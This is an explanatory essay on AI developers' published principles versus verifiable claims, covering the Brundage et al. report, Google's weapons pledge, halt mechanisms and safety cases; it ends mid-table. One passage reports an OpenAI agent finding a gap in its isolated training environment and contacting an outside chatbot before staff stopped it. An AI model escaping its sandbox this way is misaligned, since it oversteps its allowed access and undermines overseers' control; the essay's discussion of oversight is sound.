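# Verifiable Claims by AI Developers and How They Differ from AI Principles

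## The move from AI principles to claims that outsiders can check

An AI developer is an organisation that trains and releases artificial intelligence systems. Universities, governments and non-profits all do this, but most public attention goes to the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Many developers publish AI principles, which are general statements of the values or aims that guide their work, such as fairness, privacy and safety. A principle like "We put safety first" usually leaves open what would count as breaking it. A verifiable claim is specific enough that other people can look for evidence of whether it is true. For example, a company might state that an outside team tested its new model for two weeks before release. Since about 2020 researchers, and more recently some legislators, have tried to move developers from principles towards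 verifiable claims.

### The principles of 2017 to 2019

AI principles came before verifiable claims, and one of the earliest sets grew out of a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), coordinated by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, consist of 23 statements on subjects from research funding to superintelligence and have drawn 5,720 signatures. Many are very broad, such as the hope that AI will "benefit and empower as many people as possible". The safety principle is that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The principles don't specify who would verify this or how.

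Companies followed with their own principles in 2018. Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (Smith and Shum, 2018) named six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. In June, Google published seven objectives, beginning with "Be socially beneficial", and listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue, including weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google described the whole set as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products.

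OpenAI issued a Charter the same year, with principles on broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. The company aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In an unusually specific promise, it said it would stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

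In May 2019, the OECD (2019), an organisation of mostly rich countries, announced the first intergovernmental principles on AI. Its 36 members and six other countries signed up to five values-based principles and five recommendations for public policy, none of them legally binding. The OECD updated the text in May 2024, and the principles now have 47 adherents.

Companies can rewrite their own principles whenever they like, and two of these have done so. Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive published a new list in April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which names democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Nothing on the list corresponds to the promise to stop competing, though Altman expects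 periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts". Under adaptability, Altman also promises that OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its principles change. That promise is easier to check than most of the rest, since anyone can compare the old text with the new.

### The 2019 workshop and the 2020 report

In April 2019 a group of researchers met in San Francisco to discuss how AI developers might earn trust. The 35 people on the attendance list came from universities, industry laboratories and civil society. Staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings those sectors together, helped to host the meeting (*PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development*, 2020). The project produced a report with 59 authors a year later. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued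 that principles were a useful first step and that developers now needed ways to demonstrate responsible behaviour. By then more than 80 organisations had published principles, but outsiders often could not tell whether a company was following its own.

The organisers began with trust in AI development as a whole, but narrowed the subject to verifiable claims after reviewers' comments, to stay within the authors' expertise. They also admitted that the workshop had left out many perspectives. Fewer than a third of the participants were women, and too few were people of colour or from low-income communities. Two of the five lead authors worked at OpenAI, another did part of the work while there, and several contributors worked at Google. Such people know what evidence a company could produce, but their employers were among those whose claims were in question.

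Brundage and colleagues call a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely it is to be true. Verification means gathering and weighing that evidence, and it seldom ends in certainty. Computer scientists also use the term "formal verification" for a mathematical proof that software or hardware has a certain property under stated assumptions. Brundage and colleagues mean proof only where they use the word "formal". Much of what outsiders want to know about a developer, such as whether it tested a system with enough care, can't readily be proved mathematically.

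*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also defines "trust" narrowly. One party trusts another when it gains confidence in the reliability of the other's claims from evidence that those claims, or related ones, are accurate. A developer earns trust by providing such evidence, and it is trustworthy if it routinely provides enough. Ordinary trust covers more than this. In the social scientist Diego Gambetta's well-known definition, which the paper paraphrases, we trust people when we think it likely enough that they will act in ways that benefit us, or at least do us no harm. Taken literally, the narrow definition would allow a company to be trustworthy while doing something harmful, so long as it reported the harm accurately and backed up the report. The paper acknowledges this gap and lists other things that bear on whether a developer deserves trust, including its values, how far it involves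 the communities it affects, and what recourse it offers them. The narrow definition gives outsiders a question they can investigate without first having to work out a company's motives.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* uses air travel as a model of how this might work. It argues that people who board an aeroplane trust it because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround flying, not because of the manufacturer's "PR campaigns about the importance of safety". Passengers rely on engineers, regulators and accident investigators to do the checking. The paper concedes that these safeguards can fail, citing recent crashes and revelations about the engineering and management culture at Boeing. A larger difficulty with the comparison is that AI had hardly any such safeguards in 2020. The paper itself acknowledges that the field had no established techniques or best practices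 for audits.

### Institutions, software and hardware

People need to check different things depending on their role. A user may want to know how well a translation service protects sensitive documents. A regulator may have to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident, while an academic may want to study a very large model but lack industry's computing power. Developers have questions about one another, above all whether their competitors are cutting corners. Brundage and colleagues call any process that generates evidence about behaviour a "mechanism" and sort mechanisms into three families.

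Institutional mechanisms change the incentives of the people who build AI or make their conduct easier to see. The clearest example is the third-party audit. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep trade secrets, personal data and dangerous capabilities private, but they can also use those reasons as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. An independent auditor can examine the private material under secure conditions and report whether the developer's claims are accurate. Red-team exercises, in which a team plays the part of an attacker, help a developer find weaknesses that its own engineers did not anticipate. Bounties pay outsiders to look for flaws. When companies share reports of AI incidents, others can learn how systems fail in use.

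Software mechanisms concern the properties of particular AI systems. An audit trail records how a developer built and ran a system in enough detail for an investigator to reconstruct what happened. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces its outputs. Privacy-preserving machine learning techniques let developers train models while limiting who can see the underlying data, so people do not have to rely only on the company's promise of privacy.

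The hardware family covers chips and computing power. A secure enclave, for instance, is an isolated part of a computer that protects data even from an attacker who has broken into the rest of the machine. iPhones keep face-recognition data in one. At the time, secure enclaves existed mainly on general-purpose chips, while developers were moving their largest models onto specialised ones. Measuring computing power can also help auditors. If an auditor sees that a company has far more computing power than it reported using on a project, the auditor has reason to ask what the rest was used for.

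The authors make one recommendation for each of their ten preferred mechanisms:

1. A coalition of interested parties should set up a task force to research how to conduct and fund third-party audits.
2. Organisations that develop AI should run red-team exercises and share their practices and tools.
3. Developers should pilot bounties for finding bias and safety flaws.
4. Developers should share more information about AI incidents, including through joint channels.
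5. Standards bodies should work with academia and industry on audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses.
6. Developers and funders should support interpretability research, with a focus on risk assessment and auditing.
7. Developers should create, share and use privacy-preserving tools, and measure their performance against common standards.
8. Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips, or else establish best practices for using secure hardware.
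9. One or more laboratories should estimate the computing power behind a single project in great detail, and report whether others could adopt the method.
10. Government funders should give academics substantially more money for computing power, so that they can check industry's claims.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* makes ten modest recommendations. On auditing, a focus of much of the later debate, it recommends a task force to look into options. Its other recommendations are for pilots, research and one worked example. It doesn't ask legislatures to compel anything, although its conclusion says that regulation will be necessary. In a summary on its website, OpenAI said it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms, but did not name them.

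### Why verifiability is not enough

Brundage and colleagues did not expect verifiable claims alone to make developers behave responsibly. They chose "supporting" over "ensuring" for the report's title because they expected gradual improvement. One obstacle is that narrow claims are easier to check than general ones, while the public mostly cares about the general ones. An evaluator can establish how a system scores on a particular safety test far more easily than whether the system is safe. Another obstacle is that nobody may bother to check. Customers who say they value privacy often choose convenience or a familiar brand, and Brundage and colleagues did not think customers should bear the burden of checking anyway. Even when someone shows a claim to be false, the people it harms may lack the political power to get anything corrected.

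Governments can reduce the last two problems by requiring developers to produce evidence and penalising those who mislead. The first is harder to address because, although a law can compel a company to publish its test results, concluding from them that a system is safe still requires argument and judgement. The paper adds that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that public oversight has to align developers' incentives with the public interest. The Partnership on AI likewise called the mechanisms insufficient without appropriate formal regulation.

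### Trust and trustworthiness

In December 2021, twelve of the 59 authors restated the case in *Science*. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that principles often leave a gap between the "what" and the "how" of trustworthy development. They wanted developers to be able to earn trust "if they are trustworthy" and not otherwise. Without this, they warned, misconduct by some developers could cause a general loss of trust in AI. The public would then suffer the harm from bad systems and also miss the benefits of good ones.

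The article is much shorter than the report and drops the three hardware mechanisms. Avin and colleagues divide the remaining seven by how they work. Red-team exercises, audit trails, interpretability and privacy tools help developers improve their own practice. Audits, bounties and incident sharing give people outside the company a reason to evaluate it and a way to pass on what they find. Avin and colleagues say that auditing can add to trust only if people trust the auditors and a failed audit has meaningful consequences. If a company can fail an audit without consequences, the public learns little from it about how the company will behave next.

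Efforts to make AI developers' claims checkable had made some early progress by 2021. That July, Twitter offered bounties to researchers who could find bias in its image-cropping algorithm. The Partnership on AI was experimenting with a database of AI incidents, and the European Commission had proposed a law that provided for incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by early December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors before the end of the month. Three US states had also laid the groundwork for audits of the most capable models, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It is less certain whether auditors can do the job, because the systems are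 changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

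## Why stated principles do not let outsiders judge a developer

In its 2018 principles, Google promised that its AI technologies would be "subject to appropriate human direction and control". Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google has kept this promise. "Appropriate" control might mean that an engineer approves each output, or that a manager reads a monthly summary. The promise doesn't specify which systems need a supervisor or when the supervisor must be able to stop them, so it doesn't commit Google's engineers to doing anything in particular. Most of their work also takes place inside the company, where outsiders can't watch it. The principles set no penalty for an unsupervised system, even one that outsiders learn about, and name nobody who could impose one.

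Brundage and colleagues saw the same four weaknesses in AI principles generally: vague wording, unclear requirements, conduct that outsiders can't see, and no way to hold a company to account. There is some evidence on how much each weakness matters.

### What AI guidelines agree on

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI and sorted their contents by theme. The collection includes the Asilomar principles, OpenAI's Charter and Google's 2018 list. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies wrote 18. About 88% of the 84 appeared after 2016.

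| Theme | Guidelines that mention it (of 84) | Some of the ideas it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
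| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, peace, the common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No theme appears in all 84 documents, but the five most common each appear in more than half. These counts probably overstate the agreement, because each theme covers a range of ideas. A guideline on publishing source code and one on giving explanations in plain language both count towards transparency, although a company could easily do one without the other.

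When Jobin and colleagues read the passages behind the counts, they found that the documents differ on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. Few of the documents define responsibility. Some assign it to developers or designers, others to institutions or the whole industry, and they also differ on whether an AI system could be accountable. On beneficence, companies' guidelines tend to describe benefits to customers, while others refer to everyone, to humanity or to "all sentient creatures".

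Jobin and colleagues also found that pursuing one principle can interfere with another. A developer may want larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but protecting privacy may require it to give people more control over their data, including the power to withhold it. The developer can therefore appeal to fairness when it collects more data and to privacy when it collects less. Unless it states which principle comes first, an outsider can't use its principles to criticise either decision. The researchers found that existing guidelines didn't make clear which principles should take priority or how to resolve conflicts between them.

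In the guidelines, proposals for audits to improve transparency came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while the private sector mostly suggested technical solutions. An audit lets someone else examine the developer, but a technical solution may leave outsiders relying on the developer's word that it works.

This study examined only documents, so it can't show how the people who wrote them behaved. It also covers a fairly narrow part of the world. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34 of the 84 guidelines, and African and South American countries are represented only through international bodies.

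### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

A vague principle could still be useful if it changed what a company's staff did. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers who had at least five years' experience. They used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, which intends the code to "serve as a basis for ethical decision making".

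The participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned only that strong ethical standards were central to the company's culture. The rest learned that the ACM code was central to the culture, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. Seven scenarios came from dilemmas posted on an online forum for software engineers, and four came from an earlier study of business students.

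McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any scenario between participants who had seen the code of ethics and those who hadn't, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

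Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal may have made more difference than the code. None of the nineteen students who mentioned Volkswagen afterwards had agreed to write the software, and the other students were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might learn more from notorious cases than from a code. The experiment can't establish that, because the researchers didn't choose who knew the story, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

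The main result has several limitations. The study might have missed a small effect, and it measured what people said they would do. The control group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a one-line principle. It found that the detail added nothing measurable, but it didn't test whether either was better than saying nothing about ethics. Earlier research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no significant effect.

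Enforcement may explain some of the difference. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) describes a meta-analysis of studies on codes and professional behaviour, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct. Codes had an effect only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Outsiders can read a company's code on its website, but they usually can't see whether managers enforce it.

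### The comparison with medicine

Medicine is the best-known field in which broad ethical principles seem to work. Its four classic principles are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice, and many AI guidelines resemble them. Mittelstadt argues that the resemblance is misleading because AI development lacks four things that help doctors put principles into practice.

One difference is that doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. An AI company owes its main duty to its shareholders, and the people its systems affect may not even be its customers. A defendant, for example, has no say in which software a court uses to help decide a sentence. Hospitals have budgets and drug companies seek profits, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation prevents those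 pressures from overriding patients' welfare. That seems right, but it means the contrast depends at least as much on regulation as on what doctors want. Mittelstadt accepts that if AI ethics led to similar regulation, the principles could count as a success.

Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847 and has since expanded it into detailed guidance on particular practices. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines and may never learn of the harm their design decisions cause. But old and respected principles do not guarantee that a profession will police itself. Doctors had the Hippocratic tradition long before the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 came in response to Tuskegee and other abuses.

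The third difference is in methods. Hospitals have ethics committees, licensing boards and past cases to help them apply a principle to a particular patient. In 2019, most methods for building values into technology had been tried mainly in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker. More importantly, Mittelstadt argues that each step from a principle to a technical requirement involves a new judgement, which agreement on the principle doesn't justify. Two companies can sincerely endorse fairness and still build systems that treat the same applicant differently. Developers have done more to put their principles into practice since 2019. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, for instance, sets out protocols for testing its most powerful models and limiting their risks, and the company's *Our AI Principles* presents the framework as an application of those principles. But Google wrote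 both documents and decides how one follows from the other.

The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose their licence, and patients can sue for malpractice. The ACM can expel a member, but in most countries that person can keep writing software. Mittelstadt thought stronger legal and professional mechanisms were unlikely in the near term. Some US states have moved faster than he expected by preparing for audits.

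Accountability looks like the most important of the four. The first contrast rests largely on regulation, and Tuskegee suggests that history and professional culture can fail without it. Mittelstadt's recommendations include independent ethical audits and possibly licences for people who develop high-risk systems, starting with products such as facial recognition for the police.

### Ethics washing

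Critics use the term "ethics washing" for publishing ethical principles to look responsible without changing one's behavior. They often suspect that the aim is to put off regulation, a suspicion Mittelstadt finds "difficult to dismiss". A company gives up nothing by signing a code without enforceable obligations, and its reputation can benefit at once. Such declarations also give policymakers a reason not to pass new laws.

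The charge of insincerity is nearly as hard to check as the principles themselves, because it concerns motives. A cynical company can publish the same list as a sincere one just as easily, so the list is poor evidence of whether a company is sincere. Within a company, the staff who draft the principles may also believe in them more than the executives who approve them.

Principles can do harm even when nobody intends to deceive, because people who trust a developer for talking about ethics may stop asking for evidence. Jobin and colleagues found that several guidelines, especially from the private sector, recommended building public trust in AI through education and raising awareness. A smaller number warned that more trust could mean less scrutiny.

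One sign of sincerity is giving up something valuable, such as a contract. Google did this in 2018.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google had developed AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018, and dozens resigned the following month, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and published its principles a few days later. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had not specified how the company would be accountable for following the principles.

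Some of the four exclusions in Google's principles were easier to check than others. Google pledged to avoid technologies likely to cause "overall harm", except where it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Since Google would make that judgment itself, an outsider could hardly prove a breach. The pledge on weapons, which also covered other technologies whose main purpose was to "directly facilitate injury", made no exception for benefits, so a contract to build a missile guidance system would have broken it.

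Even this pledge left room for argument. Google said that it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) also describes a Google contract called Project Nimbus, which supplies advanced AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. The Intercept was already reporting on Nimbus in 2022, when the pledge was still in place. Google could argue that general-purpose tools don't have injury as their principal purpose. A critic could reply that supplying a weapons manufacturer directly facilitates injury. Outsiders can't settle the matter from the wording of the pledge, because they would need to know how the customers used the tools.

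The pledge had no end date, but a version of the principles published as a separate document, Google's *AI Principles*, said that the list of excluded applications "may evolve". On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. It explained the revision in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*, which described AI as now in general use and pointed to global competition for leadership in it. Google argued that democracies should lead and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security". The post did not mention that Google had dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance.

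Reporters could confirm this because the old text had survived. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) relied on screenshots, and *Google erases promise not to use AI technology for weapons or surveillance* (Maruf) used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, accused Google of breaking its promise. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, disagreed. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). Outsiders could not check this by comparing the two versions of the text, because only Google's leaders could know whether their intent had changed.

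The revised principles commit Google to projects whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Google also promises "appropriate human oversight" in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The reference to international law gives outsiders one standard that Google did not write, though the promise is loosely worded. Before February 2025, evidence of weapons work could have shown that Google had broken its word. Now Google can answer that it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and it doesn't have to publish its reasoning.

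In July 2025 the Department of Defense chose Google and three other companies to help it use AI in national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In April 2026 Google announced a contract for classified military work. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese article, relays the terms that the BBC described that October. The Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control. The 2018 principles, the 2025 principles and, in translation, the contract all use the word "appropriate", and its meaning is no clearer in the contract than in the 2018 principles.

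Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts for compliance with its AI Principles. Outsiders can't observe these reviews, and once the models are running on classified systems, Google itself may see little of how they are used. 王 reports that Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, said the company seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses and only limited knowledge of them. If Kirsch is right, Google couldn't show that human control was appropriate.

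Former employees describe the contract differently from the BBC. Alex Turner, another researcher who left Google DeepMind over the deal, wrote in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google had handed over its AI without restrictions on "killer robots or mass AI spying". Turner had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which Google did not adopt. The two accounts may be compatible if the limits the BBC described aren't binding, but an outsider would have to read the full contract to find out. Such documents are hard to obtain. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which cover military work by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

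Turner also holds individual executives to their promises. In Transformer, he wrote that Hassabis and Jeff Dean, another senior figure at Google, had pledged in 2018 not to participate in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks this pledge obliged Dean to threaten to resign over the contract. That is a demanding reading, since signing a general contract isn't obviously the same as supporting autonomous weapons. Still, the pledge names a kind of weapon and the people who promised to avoid it, so critics can at least ask those people whether they kept their promise.

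### What principles are good for

Google's critics could make their case partly because Google had published its principles. Without the 2018 list, they would have had to rely on their own views about military AI, and the company could have replied that it had never agreed with those views. A published principle is a criterion the developer has accepted as fair. It can still be useful after the developer withdraws it, because outsiders can ask what has changed and who decided.

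Principles can also help staff. McNamara and colleagues, despite their own negative result, cite earlier writers who found that a code of ethics makes managers clarify what they consider ethical, lets employees think about a problem before they face it, and gives them a reason to refuse an unethical instruction. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that she had lost confidence in the company's commitment to its professed values, according to 王. She might have left anyway, but the stated values gave her a way to explain her decision to colleagues and the public. Resigning is a serious sacrifice for an employee, though, and Mittelstadt argues that the public shouldn't have to depend on it.

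Vague principles also have advantages. Nobody drafting principles in 2018 could have foreseen every use of the models of 2026, and a broad commitment to avoid harm covers uses that a list would miss. People may also follow the letter of a precise rule and ignore its spirit. Mittelstadt reports that professionals often do this by treating codes as checklists. A company that promised only to run a particular safety test could pass the test, release a dangerous system and truthfully say that it had kept its promise, but its broader principles would give critics grounds to object.

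Brundage and colleagues welcomed that many principles converge on concerns such as safety, security, fairness and privacy. These shared concerns help people decide which precise claims to ask for. For example, a developer that has promised "appropriate human oversight" can hardly object to being asked who oversees a particular system and whether that person can switch it off.

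## What makes a claim verifiable

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it handles its most capable models from training to release. OpenAI says a central system called Control Room stops the output of a model in research use within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the stop happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if researchers have not built an off switch into their own programs. Someone with access could test this claim by giving the order and timing the stop, which nobody could do with Google's 2018 promise of "appropriate human direction and control".

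### The parts of a claim

A fully specified claim has seven parts. OpenAI's claim about halting supplies most of them.

| Part | OpenAI's halting claim |
|---|---|
| System or practice | Research jobs that run OpenAI's most capable models |
| Property | The model's output stops |
| Conditions | Control Room has received a halt order |
| Threshold | 35 seconds |
| Period | Current practice as of November 2026, with no end date |
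| Evidence that would refute it | A job still producing output 36 seconds after an order |
| Who can obtain that evidence | OpenAI's staff, and any outsiders to whom OpenAI gives access |

Many claims lack a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 promises not to deploy a model that reaches "High" capability, the lower of two danger levels, until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations. An outsider who thinks the remaining risk is too large can't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

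The scope of a claim can also be unclear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers "frontier models" as California law defines them and "general-purpose models with systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act. Outsiders can check a model against these definitions, which OpenAI didn't write. But the framework applies to internal models only "in some cases", in connection with the risk that something gets around oversight. Without more detail, outsiders can't tell whether it covers a particular internal model.

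Even an exact claim may leave out what matters most. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) found a gap in its isolated training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The 35-second limit applies only after someone has given the order, so an evaluator could confirm it without learning how long staff take to decide.

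Developers have the most control over the last part, access to the evidence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) somewhat reduces that control. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify what the companies say. Under such a law, a state official may be able to check a claim that a customer cannot.

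### Why verifiability comes in degrees

For an outside evaluator checking the 35-second claim, OpenAI's word is weak evidence, logs of past halts would be stronger, and unannounced halts that the evaluator chose and timed would be stronger still. If 100 randomly chosen halts all succeed, the evaluator can say with about 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of halts fail, because a system with a 3% failure rate would pass 100 tests in a row only about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A thousand successes would lower the limit to about 0.3%, but no number of successes would lower it to zero. A single failure would refute the claim as worded.

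This calculation assumes that the test halts resemble the ones staff will need in an emergency. OpenAI has run 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, and stopping a few small jobs might be weak evidence that staff could stop an operation of that size. How far a claim has been verified therefore depends on how much evidence there is, who collected it, and how much people have to infer from it.

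Formal verification could prove mathematically that the halting program, as written, sends the stop signal in time for every possible input, which testing can't do. But the proof would assume, for example, that the network delivers messages and that the computers run the program correctly. Someone would still need ordinary evidence that those assumptions hold in OpenAI's data centres. Brundage and colleagues use "verifiable" in a looser sense that includes such evidence.

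### Six sample claims

Brundage and colleagues list six claims that a developer might make but do not rank them. The table puts the claims in a plausible order, from easiest to hardest to check.

| Claim | What would count against it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| We will follow the data usage protocols that we have specified | Logs of a use that the protocols forbid | Outsiders need the logs |
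| We will weigh the risks and benefits of publishing AI systems together with qualified third parties | A published system that no third party assessed | "Appropriately qualified" is open to argument |
| The cloud services that run our systems are secure | A successful break-in | No level of security is given, and break-ins can go unnoticed |
| We will assess and report any harmful effects of our systems on society | A harm that the developer failed to report | Someone has to find the harm and trace it to the system |
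| We will not create or sell AI systems that are intended to cause harm | Internal documents that show a harmful purpose | Intentions are private, and buyers may have their own |
| Broadly, we will act in line with society's interests | Almost nothing that everyone would accept | People disagree about what those interests are |

The claim about data comes first because the developer has already written down the standard in its data protocols, so an auditor only has to check whether the developer followed them. That advantage disappears if the protocols are loose, because a developer could hardly break a protocol that allows any use "to improve our services."

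The fourth and fifth claims are similarly verifiable. A contract with a weapons manufacturer may be easier to find than a gradual harm to society. But once a journalist has documented a harm, anyone can look up whether the developer reported it, while people can still dispute what the developer intended by a contract.

A developer could rewrite the fourth claim by choosing one system and one kind of harm. A company that sells a model for screening job applicants might say:

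> By 31 March 2027 we will publish selection rates by sex and age group for every employer that used our model on at least 10,000 applicants in 2026. A university team will calculate the rates from our logs and may publish them without our approval. We will list every case in which one group's rate was below four-fifths of another's.

This version specifies a system, a threshold, a deadline and someone outside the company who can obtain the evidence. It no longer covers "any" harm, and it would miss an applicant whom the model unfairly rejected for some other reason.

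Rewriting the promise about society's interests takes more away. One possible version is:

> In 2027, we will not release any new model until 30 days after we publish our safety assessment, the objections of a nine-member panel appointed by the state legislature, and our reply to each objection.

Anyone could check the dates and read the replies, but the company could answer every objection badly, release the model anyway and still keep its promise. A promise to obey a majority of the panel would be just as easy to check and would constrain the company far more. But nine people are a poor substitute for society, so the company would need several such promises to cover much of what it seems to offer in the original sentence.

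### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

Since the public mostly cares about broad claims, a developer needs a way to connect them to the narrow ones that people can check. Safety engineers use a method called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which is common in the aviation, nuclear and defence industries. Brundage and colleagues drew on it for their account of verifiable claims, and by 2020 researchers had begun to apply it to AI. In outline, an engineer using the method does the following:

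1. States the top-level claim, such as "this reactor is safe to operate".
2. Replaces its vague terms with definite ones. Engineers call this step concretion. For a reactor, "safe" might become a maximum yearly probability of a serious release of radiation.
3. Splits the claim into subclaims that would together establish it, and repeats this until each subclaim is narrow enough to support directly. Any claim left without support is an assumption, and the engineer labels it as one.
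4. Attaches evidence to the lowest subclaims. It can come from the design, the development process, past experience, tests or formal analysis.
5. Writes out the argument that leads from each piece of evidence to its subclaim, and from the subclaims to the claim above. An argument can be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative.
6. Invites other people to look for reasons why an argument might fail. New information can overturn the conclusion at any time.

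Engineers also often test one object and draw a conclusion about another, such as a different valve of the same design. Or they calculate one quantity from others, such as a plant's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Each inference needs its own justification. For example, the untested valve might come from a different factory.

Public statements about AI often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the conclusion. For example, a developer reports that a model scored poorly on a test of hacking skills and concludes that it can't help hackers much. That follows only if the test covers the skills hackers need, the model performed as well as it could, and users can't get better results with extra tools. If the developer states these assumptions, a critic can accept the score and still dispute one of them.

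Engineers call the finished document an assurance case, or a safety case when the top-level claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, built to withstand challenge, that a system is "acceptably safe" for use in "a given context". Each safety case has to specify what counts as acceptable and the conditions of use. In some industries, regulators grant a certificate only if they find the argument satisfactory. The document also helps engineers, officials and certifiers find the exact step on which they disagree.

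### A worked example

Brundage and colleagues say that a claim similar to "this model was developed in accordance with our safety principles" would need many kinds of evidence, but they don't break it down. An imaginary developer might have three principles: it tests models for dangerous abilities before release, it ensures that people can stop them, and it releases only models that pose a low risk of severe harm.

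The first step is to define the claim's vague terms. "This model" has to mean the exact version that customers use, and "developed" has to cover the whole period from the first training run to release. "Our safety principles" should mean the text as it stood when training began. Otherwise, the developer could make the claim true by editing the principles afterwards. "Severe harm" is broad, so this example covers only serious cyberattacks. A complete case would need a separate branch for each other kind of severe harm.

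| Subclaim | Evidence | Argument | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
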